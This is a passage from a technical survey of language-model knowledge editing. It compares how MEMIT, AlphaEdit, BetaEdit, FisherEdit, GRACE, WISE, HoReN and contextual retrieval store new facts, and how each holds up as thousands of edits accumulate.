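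*Forgetting Is Not a Fix* (2026) found much larger effects with a different editor, which erases concepts by subtracting precomputed changes from a model's weights. If these changes were independent, applying them together or one after another would give the same result. When the sequential version recalculated each change, the two results differed by 61–71% of the size of the edit in all three models tested. Order mattered more for overlapping concepts. In one model, the order in which the editor erased two Paris landmarks determined whether a third, uninvolved concept survived.

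The inputs to the edited layers also drifted further with each erasure, and some of the erased knowledge came back after later, unrelated erasures. Each edit may be a linear change to one matrix, but the layers around it are nonlinear, so the keys for the next edit can depend on all the edits before it.

### Editors that improve with use

In some cases, earlier edits make later ones work better. In *More Edits, More Stable*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied MALMEN, RLEdit and UltraEdit, three editors that keep working over many edits. For each fact, all three calculate a weight change from the key and the error signal at the layer's output, which shows how that output should change to make the new answer more likely. They first normalize both vectors by subtracting a running mean from each entry and dividing by a running standard deviation.

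The editor updates these statistics after every batch. If a batch contains n facts and the total so far is N, the new mean is

m_new = m_old + (n/N)(batch mean − m_old)

If batches are equal in size, the second makes up half of the mean when it is added, and the hundredth only 1%. The statistics are therefore rough for the first few edits and much steadier for later ones.

When Ma and colleagues removed the normalization, performance collapsed in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They also tested the second half of a long sequence of edits with and without the first half, and found that it worked better when the editor had already made the first half.

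This seems to contradict the idea that every edit uses up some of a memory's limited capacity, but the earlier edits also gave the editor better statistics, which could outweigh the extra interference. Ma and colleagues' method, StableEdit, makes some warm-up edits before the ones that matter to get this benefit. Subtracting the mean may also reduce interference directly, because it removes the part of the error signal that all the edits share. Cao and colleagues found that edits do more damage when they push the output in similar directions.

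Ma and colleagues explain mathematically why normalization should keep a model stable. They argue that as the estimates improve, normalization and a least-squares update together keep the weight changes limited in size and nearly perpendicular to one another. Small weight changes then keep the error signals from drifting, which keeps the estimates accurate.

The argument is partly circular because it requires changes in the true mean and spread of the error signals to shrink over time, faster than 1/t. The true values can't be observed, so the paper checks that the running estimates settled down. But a running mean settles anyway, because each new batch has a smaller weight. The paper's bound on the error in the estimated spread also contains a term that doesn't shrink to zero, however many edits are made.

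How long these editors keep working also depends on whether edits arrive in batches or one at a time. Ma and colleagues made 20,000 edits with RLEdit and UltraEdit in 200 batches. When Liu and colleagues used RLEdit to edit Llama-3-8B-Instruct one fact at a time, the editor's efficacy on CounterFact fell from 88.0% after 300 edits to zero after 6,000.

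## Does protecting old keys protect old knowledge?

In MEMIT, a heavier weight on the old outputs protects them better but makes new facts harder to write. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tried to avoid this compromise by changing the matrix only in directions that old keys don't use. If a model stores its facts under keys, the old facts should then survive any number of edits. AlphaEdit outlasted MEMIT in most of the earlier comparisons, but later studies suggest that it protects old keys only partly and that much of its stability has other causes. If so, its success is weaker evidence for the key–value view than it first appears.

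### Finding the unused directions

AlphaEdit starts from K₀K₀ᵀ, the matrix that stands for old knowledge in MEMIT. Fang and colleagues estimate it from the keys of 100,000 Wikipedia facts, then proceed in four steps:

1. They find the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ, which are perpendicular directions that together span the key space. Each direction u has an eigenvalue, μ = uᵀK₀K₀ᵀu = ‖K₀ᵀu‖², which adds up the squared components of all the old keys along u. It is large if old keys use the direction heavily and zero if none of them uses it.
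2. They discard every direction whose eigenvalue is above a threshold of 0.01, and put the rest side by side as the columns of a matrix U₀.
3. They compute the projector P = U₀U₀ᵀ. Multiplying a key by P keeps its part in the remaining directions and removes everything else.
4. They replace the weight change Δ with ΔP.

If the remaining eigenvalues are exactly zero, this protects the old keys completely. An eigenvalue of zero means that ‖K₀ᵀu‖² = 0, so u is perpendicular to every old key. Then U₀ᵀK₀ = 0, and

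ΔPK₀ = ΔU₀(U₀ᵀK₀) = 0

The edited matrix therefore returns (W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀, the same outputs as before, however large Δ is.

Since the projector should protect the old outputs, AlphaEdit drops MEMIT's penalty for changing them. It looks for the Δ that minimizes

‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔPK_p‖² + ‖ΔP‖²

The first term measures how far the new facts are from their target values. In the second, K_p holds the keys of earlier edits, so the term penalizes changes to what the matrix returns for them. The third penalizes large weight changes. With R = V₁ − WK₁ for the residuals, setting the derivative to zero gives

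ΔP(K₁K₁ᵀP + K_pK_pᵀP + I) = RK₁ᵀP

and multiplying by the inverse of the bracket gives the update:

ΔP = RK₁ᵀP(K₁K₁ᵀP + K_pK_pᵀP + I)⁻¹

AlphaEdit thus combines a projector, protection for earlier edits and a penalty on the size of each update. Only the projector was new to this kind of editing, but any of the three could make a long series of edits more stable.

### The cost of avoiding old keys

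A two-dimensional example shows the projector's drawback. Suppose every old key lies along (1, 0), so the only free direction is (0, 1). The new key is (0.954, 0.3), which has length one but a component of only 0.3 in the free direction.

Without the projector, the smallest change that adds a residual r to this key's output is r multiplied by the row (0.954, 0.3), and its size equals the length of r. With the projector, the change can act only on the key's second coordinate, which is 0.3. To add all of r, the change must be r multiplied by (0, 3.33), which is about 3.3 times as large.

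The projected edit leaves the outputs for the old keys unchanged, whereas the plain edit would move the output for one of them, (1, 0), by 0.954 of the residual. But the projected edit may move the output for a key that wasn't among the old ones more than the plain edit would. The key (0.8, 0.6) has a component of 0.6 in the free direction, so the projected edit moves its output by twice the residual, compared with 0.94 of the residual for the plain edit.

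The size penalty discourages large changes, so some edits will fall short of the full residual. With the penalty in the formula above, the best projected edit delivers 0.09/(1 + 0.09), or 8%, of the residual, while the best plain edit delivers half. Real keys don't have length one, so these percentages don't carry over to real models, but a fact is still harder to write when less of its key lies in the free directions.

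### Results at 2,000 edits

Fang and colleagues wrote 2,000 facts into each of three models in batches of 100. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) repeated the experiment with the published code. The table shows CounterFact results under the usual lenient scoring.

| Model and editor | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, unedited | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
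| MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| AlphaEdit, original study | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |
| AlphaEdit, reproduction | 99.3 | 93.4 | 69.0 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.2 | 18.6 | 83.1 |
| MEMIT | 98.6 | 95.5 | 63.6 |
| AlphaEdit, original study | 99.8 | 96.4 | 75.5 |
| AlphaEdit, reproduction | 99.8 | 96.1 | 75.7 |

The reproduction closely matches the original, including for GPT-2 XL and zsRE. AlphaEdit's advantage is large in Llama-3-8B. In GPT-J, MEMIT wrote almost as many facts as AlphaEdit but did more damage to facts about similar subjects.

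AlphaEdit also damaged outputs for similar subjects, although it is meant to preserve old outputs. In Llama-3-8B, specificity fell by more than 20 points. The neighbours' keys may have had components in the directions that AlphaEdit left open to editing, as the key (0.8, 0.6) did in the example. Specificity also depended on the sample of old keys. When Fang and colleagues estimated K₀K₀ᵀ from a tenth of the data, specificity in Llama-3-8B dropped from 67.9% to 56.1%, while efficacy stayed above 95%.

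General abilities held up better. Fang and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B on six language tasks and found no decline after 3,000 edits with AlphaEdit, whereas scores with the other editors were approaching zero after 2,000.

Suresh and Hariharan could not reproduce the scores for generated text. For Llama-3-8B, their score for how well the text fits the new fact was 3.4, compared with 32.4 in the original study. Even the unedited model scored only 3.6, partly because the published code has a fault in how it generates text for several prompts at once. Correcting this fault brought the unedited models closer to the published figures, but the edited models' text remained incoherent. Either the code has another fault, or the edits do damage that comparing the probabilities of two objects can't detect.

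### Newer models

Suresh and Hariharan also made 2,000 edits to five models that Fang and colleagues hadn't tested. The first three columns give CounterFact scores, and the last gives efficacy under zsRE's stricter scoring.

| Model | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Efficacy on zsRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 91.7 | 87.0 | 60.0 | 88.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97.5 | 90.9 | 66.5 | 92.9 |
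| Qwen2.5-3B | 99.8 | 88.8 | 80.0 | 96.8 |
| Phi-3 (3.8B) | 48.9 | 50.0 | 49.7 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 45.3 | 48.2 | 55.2 | 0.4 |

AlphaEdit worked best in Qwen2.5-3B, where specificity fell by only four points. It failed completely in Phi-3 and Gemma-2.

The Phi-3 result provides little evidence about protecting keys. Before any edit, the model gave the test answers "Paris" and "Berlin" almost equal probability, and it got only 2% of the zsRE prompts right. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that the code doesn't suit Phi-3, which merges some matrices that other models keep separate.

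Gemma-2 rescales the MLP layer's output before adding it to the running state, so the state no longer receives exactly what the down-projection returns. Suresh and Hariharan think this breaks the assumption that a change to W carries over linearly. They didn't test this explanation by correcting for the rescaling, but if they are right, the problem lies in how the editor writes new values, not in the projector.

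### Longer series of edits

Suresh and Hariharan continued to 10,000 edits. AlphaEdit remained stable up to about 3,000, as in the original study, but by 5,000 its CounterFact scores had fallen to about chance.

| Efficacy after | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 |
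| GPT-J | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 |

GPT-J's score at 5,000 edits is probably faulty, since 5,000 further edits are unlikely to have repaired the model. Its scores on general language tasks declined only gradually over the same range, and in "Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last" it survived about 17,000 edits with AlphaEdit. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is real.

The losses in Llama-3-8B are easier to believe because they appear in several tests. Its score on MMLU (1 is perfect) fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 over 10,000 edits. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, its score fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1, with the sharpest drop after about 5,000 edits. XSTest measures whether a model refuses unsafe requests but answers harmless ones that sound dangerous. Llama-3-8B's score on it held steady until about 5,000 edits and then fell sharply.

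Other studies have seen AlphaEdit fail sooner or more completely, though the difference in completeness comes mostly from scoring. *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) reports an efficacy of zero for AlphaEdit in Llama-3-8B-Instruct after 5,000 CounterFact edits, where Suresh and Hariharan report 49% for Llama-3-8B. Both figures indicate a model that has stopped working, because a broken model scores about half under Suresh and Hariharan's lenient rule and almost nothing under the strict rule in *BetaEdit*.

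Batch size probably affects when AlphaEdit fails. Writing 2,000 facts in batches of 100 means updating the weights 20 times, compared with 2,000 times for single edits. In the earlier tests on Llama-3 models, AlphaEdit failed after about 2,000 facts with single edits, but not until 8,000 with batches of 100. These studies also differ in their settings and in what they count as failure, so they don't isolate the effect of batch size. When Fang and colleagues halved the batch size, AlphaEdit still preserved general abilities up to 3,000 edits, but batches of 50 are still much larger than single edits.

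### Leakage through the projector

In practice, AlphaEdit's guarantee doesn't hold exactly. Liu and colleagues point out that K₀K₀ᵀ usually has full rank, so none of its eigenvalues is zero. The old keys then have some component in every direction, and the true null space contains only the zero vector. Projecting onto it would block every edit. AlphaEdit can write facts only because it treats eigenvalues below a threshold as zero. BetaEdit gives this threshold as 0.02.

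Each edit therefore changes the old outputs slightly. Liu and colleagues call the total change knowledge leakage and measure it as

leakage = ‖(W + Δ)K₀ − WK₀‖ = ‖ΔK₀‖

The eigenvalues show how large it can get. A change of size s along a direction with eigenvalue μ alters the old outputs by s√μ. If no direction that remains has an eigenvalue above τ, then

leakage ≤ √τ · ‖Δ‖

With the threshold τ = 0.02, leakage can be up to 14% of the size of the weight change, so a larger change allows more leakage. The projector can also make leakage worse, because writing a fact through a small part of its key requires a larger change.

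Liu and colleagues measured leakage over 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B. Leakage grew steadily with AlphaEdit, with or without the term for earlier edits, and was often higher than with MEMIT, which has no projector. This makes sense because MEMIT's objective directly penalizes ‖ΔK₀‖², while AlphaEdit's doesn't.

Their own editor, BetaEdit, keeps the projector but restores MEMIT's penalty. It also protects earlier edits more strongly by adding their keys to K₀K₀ᵀ and recomputing the projector every 1,000 edits. The table shows efficacy after 10,000 edits made one at a time, counting an edit as successful only if the new answer is the model's top answer. All three editors include a term for earlier edits.

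| Model and test | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | BetaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, CounterFact | 0 | 0 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, CounterFact | 0 | 0 | 78.5 |
| GPT-J, CounterFact | 27.2 | 82.6 | 86.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, zsRE | 93.2 | 0 | 96.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, zsRE | 90.0 | 0 | 92.1 |
| GPT-J, zsRE | 0 | 88.3 | 92.5 |

MEMIT outlasted AlphaEdit in the Llama and Qwen models. On CounterFact, MEMIT's efficacy after 5,000 edits was still 87.1% in Llama-3 and 85.3% in Qwen3, while AlphaEdit's was already zero. By 10,000 edits, MEMIT had failed too. AlphaEdit did better than MEMIT in GPT-J. The projector is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a long series of edits.

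These results also cast doubt on Fang and colleagues' original comparison of AlphaEdit with MEMIT. In their tests on Llama-3-8B, MEMIT scored 65.7% after 2,000 edits under lenient scoring, but here it scored 87.1% after 5,000 edits under strict scoring. Their paper's formula for MEMIT includes a term for earlier edits, but such low scores suggest they may have run MEMIT without it. If so, part of AlphaEdit's apparent advantage came from protecting earlier edits.

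Both of BetaEdit's additions mattered in Llama-3. Without either the restored penalty or the recomputed projector, its efficacy after 5,000 CounterFact edits was zero, compared with 89.0% with both. In GPT-J, leaving out one of them lowered efficacy by less than a point. Liu and colleagues also added the recomputed projector to MEMIT and two similar editors, and all three then kept working for 10,000 edits. A projector can evidently help over a long run of edits if it is recomputed as the edits accumulate.

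### How much the projector removes

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *FisherEdit* that AlphaEdit's projector for Llama-3-8B-Instruct is almost the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. Only a few dozen of the key's 14,336 directions have eigenvalues above the threshold, so AlphaEdit allows changes in nearly all directions.

They then switched the projector off. Across most of the range of size penalties they tried, efficacy, generalization and specificity were nearly the same with and without it. If P is the identity, AlphaEdit's update becomes

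Δ = RK₁ᵀ(K₁K₁ᵀ + K_pK_pᵀ + λI)⁻¹

where λ is the weight of the size penalty. This is MEMIT's formula with a term for earlier edits, except that λI treats all directions alike and ignores which ones the old keys use.

Changing λ made much more difference. At 0.00001, the updates grew by many orders of magnitude during the run and the scores collapsed. At 0.0001, the size of the updates spiked occasionally. From 0.001 upwards, it stayed bounded and the exact value of λ mattered little. Between 0.001 and 1, the average of the three scores varied by 0.8 points in Llama-3, 1.6 in Qwen2.5 and 0.4 in Olmo 3.

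Yang and colleagues also lowered the threshold so that the projector removed more directions. Specificity improved, but efficacy and generalization dropped sharply because, as in the two-dimensional example, much of each new key lies in the directions that old keys use. An edit that can't use those directions has to be larger or fall short of its target.

FisherEdit drops the projector and instead penalizes changes to individual weights. The penalty is the sum of F_ijΔ_ij² over all the weights, where Δ_ij is the change to a weight and F_ij is the average squared gradient of the model's error with respect to that weight. Changes to weights that strongly affect the model's predictions are therefore penalized more. Yang and colleagues estimate F_ij from 1,000 MMLU questions. FisherEdit's average score was 1.1 to 2.4 points higher than AlphaEdit's in the three models.

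Setting every F_ij to 1 turns FisherEdit into AlphaEdit without a projector, which allows a comparison at the same size penalty. These are CounterFact scores for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with λ = 0.001.

| Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain size penalty, no projector | 99.9 | 91.0 | 72.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 99.9 | 90.8 | 75.0 |
| FisherEdit | 99.9 | 90.9 | 75.7 |

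Here the projector seems to add nearly three points of specificity. Chance would not easily explain a gain that large, since AlphaEdit's specificity varied by only about 0.3 points when Yang and colleagues reshuffled the edits. The projector may therefore contribute a little more than they suggest in their summary, though the size penalty and the protection of earlier edits account for most of the result.

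Their experiments also made only about 1,000 edits in batches of 100, or roughly ten updates, so they can't show whether the projector matters after thousands of separate updates. Liu and colleagues found that a recomputed projector did matter at that scale.

### AlphaEdit as evidence for a key–value store

Even a perfect projector would be weak evidence about how models store facts. Like ROME's algebra, the equation (W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀ holds whether or not W stores any facts. If a layer returns the same outputs for ordinary text, later layers receive the same inputs and the model behaves as before, whether those outputs encode complete facts, fragments of facts spread over several layers, or something unrelated to facts.

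AlphaEdit's success neither confirms nor refutes the key–value view. It doesn't confirm the view because protecting the old keys wasn't clearly what kept the model intact. The projector allows edits in almost all directions and doesn't fully shield the old keys, and a plain size penalty does nearly as well over 1,000 edits. The success doesn't refute the view because an editor that barely protects the old keys can't show what would happen if they were fully protected.

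A defender of the view could reply that counting directions understates what the projector does. The few dozen directions it removes are the ones old keys use most, so they could contain a large share of the keys' total length. The defender could add that protecting old outputs did matter in the longer runs. When Liu and colleagues set the weight of BetaEdit's restored penalty to zero or close to it, both efficacy and specificity in Llama-3 fell to nearly zero within 5,000 edits. A much heavier weight prevented this collapse. On this reading, AlphaEdit fails because it protects old keys poorly.

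FisherEdit also depends partly on keys. A down-projection's gradients depend on its keys, so F_ij tends to be large where ordinary keys have large entries.

Two tests by Liu and colleagues suggest that the choice of protected keys also matters. In the first, they replaced the keys of earlier edits in MEMIT's formula with those of randomly chosen subjects. This limited the growth of the weights somewhat, but the edits worked less well than with the right keys. In the second, they took BetaEdit's keys from the last token of the prompt, often a common word such as "is", instead of the last token of the subject. Many edits then had similar keys, and efficacy in Llama-3 after only 300 edits was 54.7% instead of 96.8%.

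These two tests use facts that an editor wrote, and both the key–value view and the crowded-memory view predict the results. To test facts learned in training, researchers would need a set of facts that the model already recalls and whose keys overlap equally with those of the planned edits. They could protect the keys of half the facts and check whether that half survives the edits better than the other. If so, this would mean that the model needs this layer's outputs to recall those facts, although other layers might still hold part of each one.

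## Storing edits outside the original weights

An editing method can avoid damaging old knowledge by leaving the original weights unchanged and storing its edits in a side memory, a separate store or added module that the model uses as it runs. Researchers dispute whether a down-projection is a key–value store, but some side memories are built as key–value stores with one entry per fact, which makes them a useful comparison. If edits fail because stored facts interfere with one another, separate entries should prevent the failure, and any failure that remains must have another cause.

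### SERAC

*Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (2022) describes SERAC, an early editor of this kind, which adds two smaller models to the original one. The first, a scope classifier, predicts whether an edit applies to a question. It is trained on pairs of edits and questions labelled 1 (applies) or 0 (doesn't apply). The second, the counterfactual model, is trained to answer a question when given the edit that applies to it. If no edit applies, the original model answers as before.

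SERAC trains two models separately, one to recognize when a question is relevant to a stored edit and the other to answer it. Meng and colleagues note that its developers demonstrated it on up to 75 edits. SERAC also needs training examples in advance, and Yang and colleagues point out that editors of this type depend on their training data.

### GRACE's keys and radii

GRACE needs no such training. Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022), in *Aging with GRACE*, attached a list of entries to one layer of a model. Each entry has three main parts:

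- **A key**, which is the vector that entered the layer when the model processed the question being edited.
- **A value**, which is a vector that makes the later layers produce the new answer. GRACE finds it with 100 steps of gradient descent, much as ROME searches for v\*.
- **A radius**, which sets how close another question's vector must be to the key for the entry to apply.

When a new question reaches the layer, GRACE finds the nearest key by Euclidean distance. If the question lies within that key's radius, the stored value replaces the layer's output. Otherwise the layer runs normally. In GPT-style models, the replacement applies only at the last token of the prompt.

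A new edit can change the list in three ways. Suppose every new entry starts with a radius of 1.

- **Adding.** If the new question is more than 2 away from the only existing key, the two regions don't overlap, and GRACE adds an entry.
- **Widening.** If the question is 1.5 away and has the same answer as the existing entry, GRACE adds no entry and widens the existing radius from 1 to 2.
- **Splitting.** If the question is 1.5 away but has a different answer, GRACE adds an entry and gives both keys a radius of half the distance between them, 0.75.

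A linear memory returns a sum over everything it stores, so each fact adds some crosstalk to the others. GRACE returns one stored value or none, so its entries can't blend, and the number of dimensions doesn't limit how many it can store. In GRACE, the share of an edit that reaches another question is always 0 or 1, whereas in a rank-one edit it is the overlap p, which can take any value in between.

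Hartvigsen and colleagues used GRACE to make 1,000 edits to a 60-million-parameter T5 model for question answering. They scored answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer. The edited model scored 0.96 on the edited questions and 0.69 on its original test questions, down from 0.72 before editing. Fine-tuning scored 0.82 and 0.56. GRACE needed only 137 keys because many edits widened an existing entry instead of adding a new one.

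A user can also inspect the list of edits and delete an entry to undo that edit exactly, which is hard to do once thousands of edits share a matrix. The lookup made the small T5 model about 1.3 times slower. Edits also don't update related facts. In an example from Hartvigsen and colleagues, changing the model's answer about the latest pandemic in the United States from swine flu to COVID would not update its answer about the second-to-last one.

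### The cost of a narrow or wide radius

Rewording a question moves its vector away from the stored key, so a narrow radius around the key misses many paraphrases. Widening the radius covers more of them but also captures unrelated questions. If some paraphrases lie farther from the key than some unrelated questions do, no radius can include every paraphrase and exclude every unrelated question.

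Hartvigsen and colleagues tested this on T5 with rewordings held out from the edits. Larger starting radii improved results on the held-out rewordings but did more harm to the model's original answers. With a small starting radius of 0.1, about 60% of held-out questions eventually fell within some key's radius, but by then the list had grown to 547 entries.

Splitting makes the problem worse as edits accumulate. Suppose a paraphrase lies 0.5 from its key, whose radius is 1. If an edit with a different answer is then added 0.8 from that key, both radii become 0.4. The paraphrase now falls outside its key's radius, so GRACE no longer applies the right edit to it, even though the right key may still be the nearest.

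### WISE's second matrix

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *WISE*, tried to get better generalization by storing edits in a matrix again, but not the original one. WISE copies one layer's down-projection W and trains only the copy, W′. For each input, the model uses either W or W′, depending on a routing score:

score(k) = ‖(W′ − W)k‖

Here k is the layer's hidden activation, and the score measures how far the edits would move the layer's output for this input. If W′ contained a single ROME edit, the score would be the size of the overlap p times the length of the residual. WISE therefore uses the interference to recognize an edited fact. The model uses W′ in full when the edits would change the output a lot, and W when they would barely change it.

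This works only if edited questions score high and unrelated ones score low. Training penalizes the copy when an unrelated question scores above 5, an edited question scores below 20, or the gap between them is less than 10. The threshold for using W′ is the lowest score among the edited questions.

WISE is also designed to keep edits from overwriting one another. In the main experiments, it divides the edits into two groups and trains a separate copy of W on each, changing a random 20% of the copy's weights. It then merges the copies with Ties-Merge, which drops small changes, chooses a positive or negative sign for each weight, and averages the changes with that sign.

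Two random selections of 20% of the weights share about 4% of all the weights, and this overlap helped. In a test with five groups, efficacy was 73% when the selections could overlap and 64% when they couldn't. Wang and colleagues suggest that the shared weights act as anchors that help the copies fit together when they are combined into one matrix.

The table compares editors on zsRE questions in LLaMA-2-7B. Specificity is the percentage of unrelated questions for which the model's output didn't change. Here MEMIT wrote all 1,000 edits in one batch.

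| Editor | Edits | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 1 | 99 | 36 | 100 |
| GRACE | 1,000 | 93 | 8 | 100 |
| WISE | 1 | 98 | 92 | 100 |
| WISE | 1,000 | 77 | 72 | 100 |
| MEMIT | 1,000 | 69 | 65 | 62 |

GRACE kept nearly all its edits but rarely applied them to paraphrases. WISE applied most of its edits to paraphrases but lost about a fifth of them over the series. We would expect this from their designs, since WISE's edits share a matrix and can interfere with each other, even though they can't damage W.

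Routing also reduces efficacy. When Wang and colleagues removed the penalties that train the routing score, efficacy after 1,000 edits rose from 77% to 84%, but specificity fell from 100% to 72%.

They also tried keeping several side matrices and choosing the one with the highest score for each question. After 3,000 edits, the model picked the right matrix only about 60% of the time, and the average of the three scores was 73%. When they supplied the right matrix every time, the average was 82%. The stored edits were the same in both cases, so the nine-point difference came entirely from choosing the wrong matrix. After each new matrix was trained to stay inactive on some earlier edits, the model picked the right one nearly 88% of the time.

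### Why GRACE scores so low in later tests

Hartvigsen and colleagues reported that GRACE generalizes, but in later comparisons it often scores below 10% on paraphrases. This is partly because the 1,000 edits in the original test were 200 questions in five wordings each, so GRACE repeatedly received the same fact in new words and could widen the entry. Later tests usually supply one wording per fact, which gives GRACE few chances to widen an entry, but facts with different answers still cause splits.

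The type of model may matter as well. Hartvigsen and colleagues edited T5's encoder, which reads text in both directions, whereas later tests use models that read only from left to right. Wang and colleagues argue that in these models the last token's vector represents a question's meaning poorly. In LLaMA-2-7B, they found low generalization with every starting radius they tried (1, 3, 10 and 500). A huge starting radius doesn't help because GRACE's splitting rule replaces it with half the distance between two keys at the first nearby conflict. Shrinking radii can't be the only cause of low generalization, though, because GRACE scored 36% on paraphrases after a single edit, when no split could have happened.

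In *HoReN*, Fang, Xie and Ran (2026) separated some of these causes in LLaMA-3.1-8B. They averaged the vectors over the last 60% of the prompt's tokens, instead of using only the last token's vector, and then compared ways of matching a question to a key. The table shows results after 1,000 zsRE edits.

| Matching rule | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| GRACE's distance | 7 | 100 |
| Angle only | 33 | 100 |
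| Angle, after moving the query towards stored keys | 93 | 99 |
| Moving the query without first removing length | 75 | 7 |

Averaging over tokens barely improved on the 5% GRACE scored without it, so reliance on the last token is not the main problem here. Ignoring the vectors' lengths helped much more, which suggests that rewording a question often changes the length of its vector and pushes it outside the radius. In the last row, the edits apply too broadly, reaching most paraphrases but also almost every unrelated question.

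GRACE's efficacy is low in some recent tests too, and addressing is unlikely to be the cause there. If a test repeats the edited question exactly, the question's distance from the stored key is zero, so any radius covers it. Fang and colleagues report 43% efficacy for GRACE in a 32-billion-parameter model called SEA-LION, but their own editor reached 100% at the same layer. Their editor trains its values differently and adds them to the layer's output instead of replacing it, so GRACE's low score probably comes from how it trains or applies its values.

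Scoring and answer format also make a large difference to measured efficacy. On zsRE with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, GRACE's efficacy was 100% in the HoReN comparison but only 38% in a test by Ren and colleagues. For HoReN, Fang and colleagues counted matching tokens and stopped the answer at the correct length. Ren and colleagues let the model write freely and had another model judge the answer. They also found that edited models could produce the right next token but then return to outdated knowledge while reasoning, and this DeepSeek model reasons before it answers. GRACE's 38% is therefore weak evidence that its store lost the edits, and the two tests may also differ in other settings.

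### HoReN and DKME

HoReN keeps GRACE's list of separate entries but changes how the model finds the right one. It scales every key and query to length one, so the dot product of two vectors is their cosine similarity. Before choosing an entry, it moves the query q slightly towards the stored keys:

1. It gives each key kᵢ a weight proportional to exp(20·q·kᵢ), so the closest keys count most.
2. It averages the keys with these weights and rescales the result to length one, giving a vector q̄.
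3. It replaces q with 0.9q + 0.1q̄, again rescaled to length one.

The closest entry then applies if its cosine similarity to the new query exceeds a threshold (0.85 for LLaMA-3.1-8B). The method comes from Hopfield networks, associative memories that retrieve a stored pattern by moving an incomplete version towards the nearest complete one. Fang and colleagues prove that repeating the standard form of this step makes any query settle within the range of the stored keys, even if the query is unrelated to them. HoReN therefore takes only one small step.

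That step has partly the same effect as widening the radius. If nearly all the weight falls on one key, a similarity of 0.82 rises to 0.85, so a paraphrase that was just below the threshold now passes. If the weight is spread over many keys, the query moves towards their average instead.

Fang and colleagues compared the editors on zsRE in LLaMA-3.1-8B as edits accumulated.

| Editor | Edits | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
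|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 1,000 | 99 | 5 | 100 |
| GRACE | 10,000 | 99 | 6 | 100 |
| WISE | 1,000 | 62 | 59 | 99 |
| WISE | 10,000 | 37 | 36 | 98 |
| AlphaEdit | 1,000 | 97 | 92 | 74 |
| AlphaEdit | 10,000 | 21 | 17 | 2 |
| HoReN | 1,000 | 99 | 93 | 99 |
| HoReN | 10,000 | 99 | 92 | 96 |

AlphaEdit broke down, as weight editors often do over long series, but the two editors with separate entries kept almost all their edits. HoReN continued to 50,000 edits, with efficacy above 99% and generalization above 91%. Specificity fell gradually to 89%. Adding entries doesn't alter the old ones, so specificity probably fell because unrelated questions match an entry more often as the list grows.

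The unrelated questions in zsRE are easy to tell apart from the edited ones. Fang and colleagues also used WikiBigEdit, where the questions whose answers should stay unchanged share subjects and relations with the edits. After 1,000 edits, HoReN's efficacy was still 99%, but its generalization was 75% and its specificity was 65%, compared with 19% specificity for AlphaEdit. Separate entries protected the stored facts in both tests, but HoReN was much less accurate at matching them to the right questions when the questions were similar.

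The list also grows with every edit. A thousand edits add about 4 million parameters for the values alone, and answering a question took about 100 milliseconds, compared with 30 for WISE or AlphaEdit. WISE adds a fixed 59 million parameters however many edits it holds.

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *DKME* that many side memories forget because they don't separate addressing from storage. In WISE, for example, the difference W′ − W determines both the routing score and the new output, so training W′ on a new fact can change which old questions are routed to W′ and what it returns for them. DKME first learns a separate space for deciding which edit a question concerns, then groups the edits by clustering and stores the groups in different parts of the memory. Zheng and colleagues report that DKME balances successful edits and specificity better than other methods on three benchmarks,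 and that its results are more stable as the number of edits grows.

### Putting the edit in the prompt

The simplest side memory is a collection of sentences. Ren and colleagues tested Selective Contextual Reasoning (SCR), which retrieves relevant edits as text and gives them to the unchanged model along with the question. The table shows zsRE results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B after a series of edits. The last column covers questions that depend on the edit, such as reverse questions and questions that need further reasoning.

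| Editor | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 3.0 | 3.0 | 15.5 | 4.4 |
| ROME | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 46.0 | 35.0 | 8.0 | 7.6 |
| WISE | 2.0 | 2.0 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| GRACE | 38.0 | 3.0 | 15.5 | 4.0 |
| SCR | 90.0 | 90.0 | 15.5 | 45.3 |

The unedited model scored only 15.5% on the specificity questions, so GRACE and SCR did no measurable harm there. SCR outperformed every weight editor that Ren and colleagues tested, including in other general-purpose models. It was also best in nearly all their tests on events, where one edit involves several related statements. Ren and colleagues present SCR as a reference point more than a direct competitor, because it doesn't edit the model's parameters. It also slows answering, because retrieval takes time and the model then has to process a longer prompt.

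SCR, which compares text, did equally well on original questions and paraphrases, while the score of GRACE, which measures the distance between vectors inside the model, fell from 38% to 3%. A system that stores edits separately can therefore recognize reworded questions, but how well it does so depends on what it compares.

SCR leads on consequences for a different reason, which is that it supplies a sentence the model can combine with other knowledge as it reasons. GRACE supplies a vector for one question, and a question about a consequence has a different vector. Weight editors have to make a fact available without such a sentence, so the comparison fairly tests which method is more useful, but not how well each one stores a fact.

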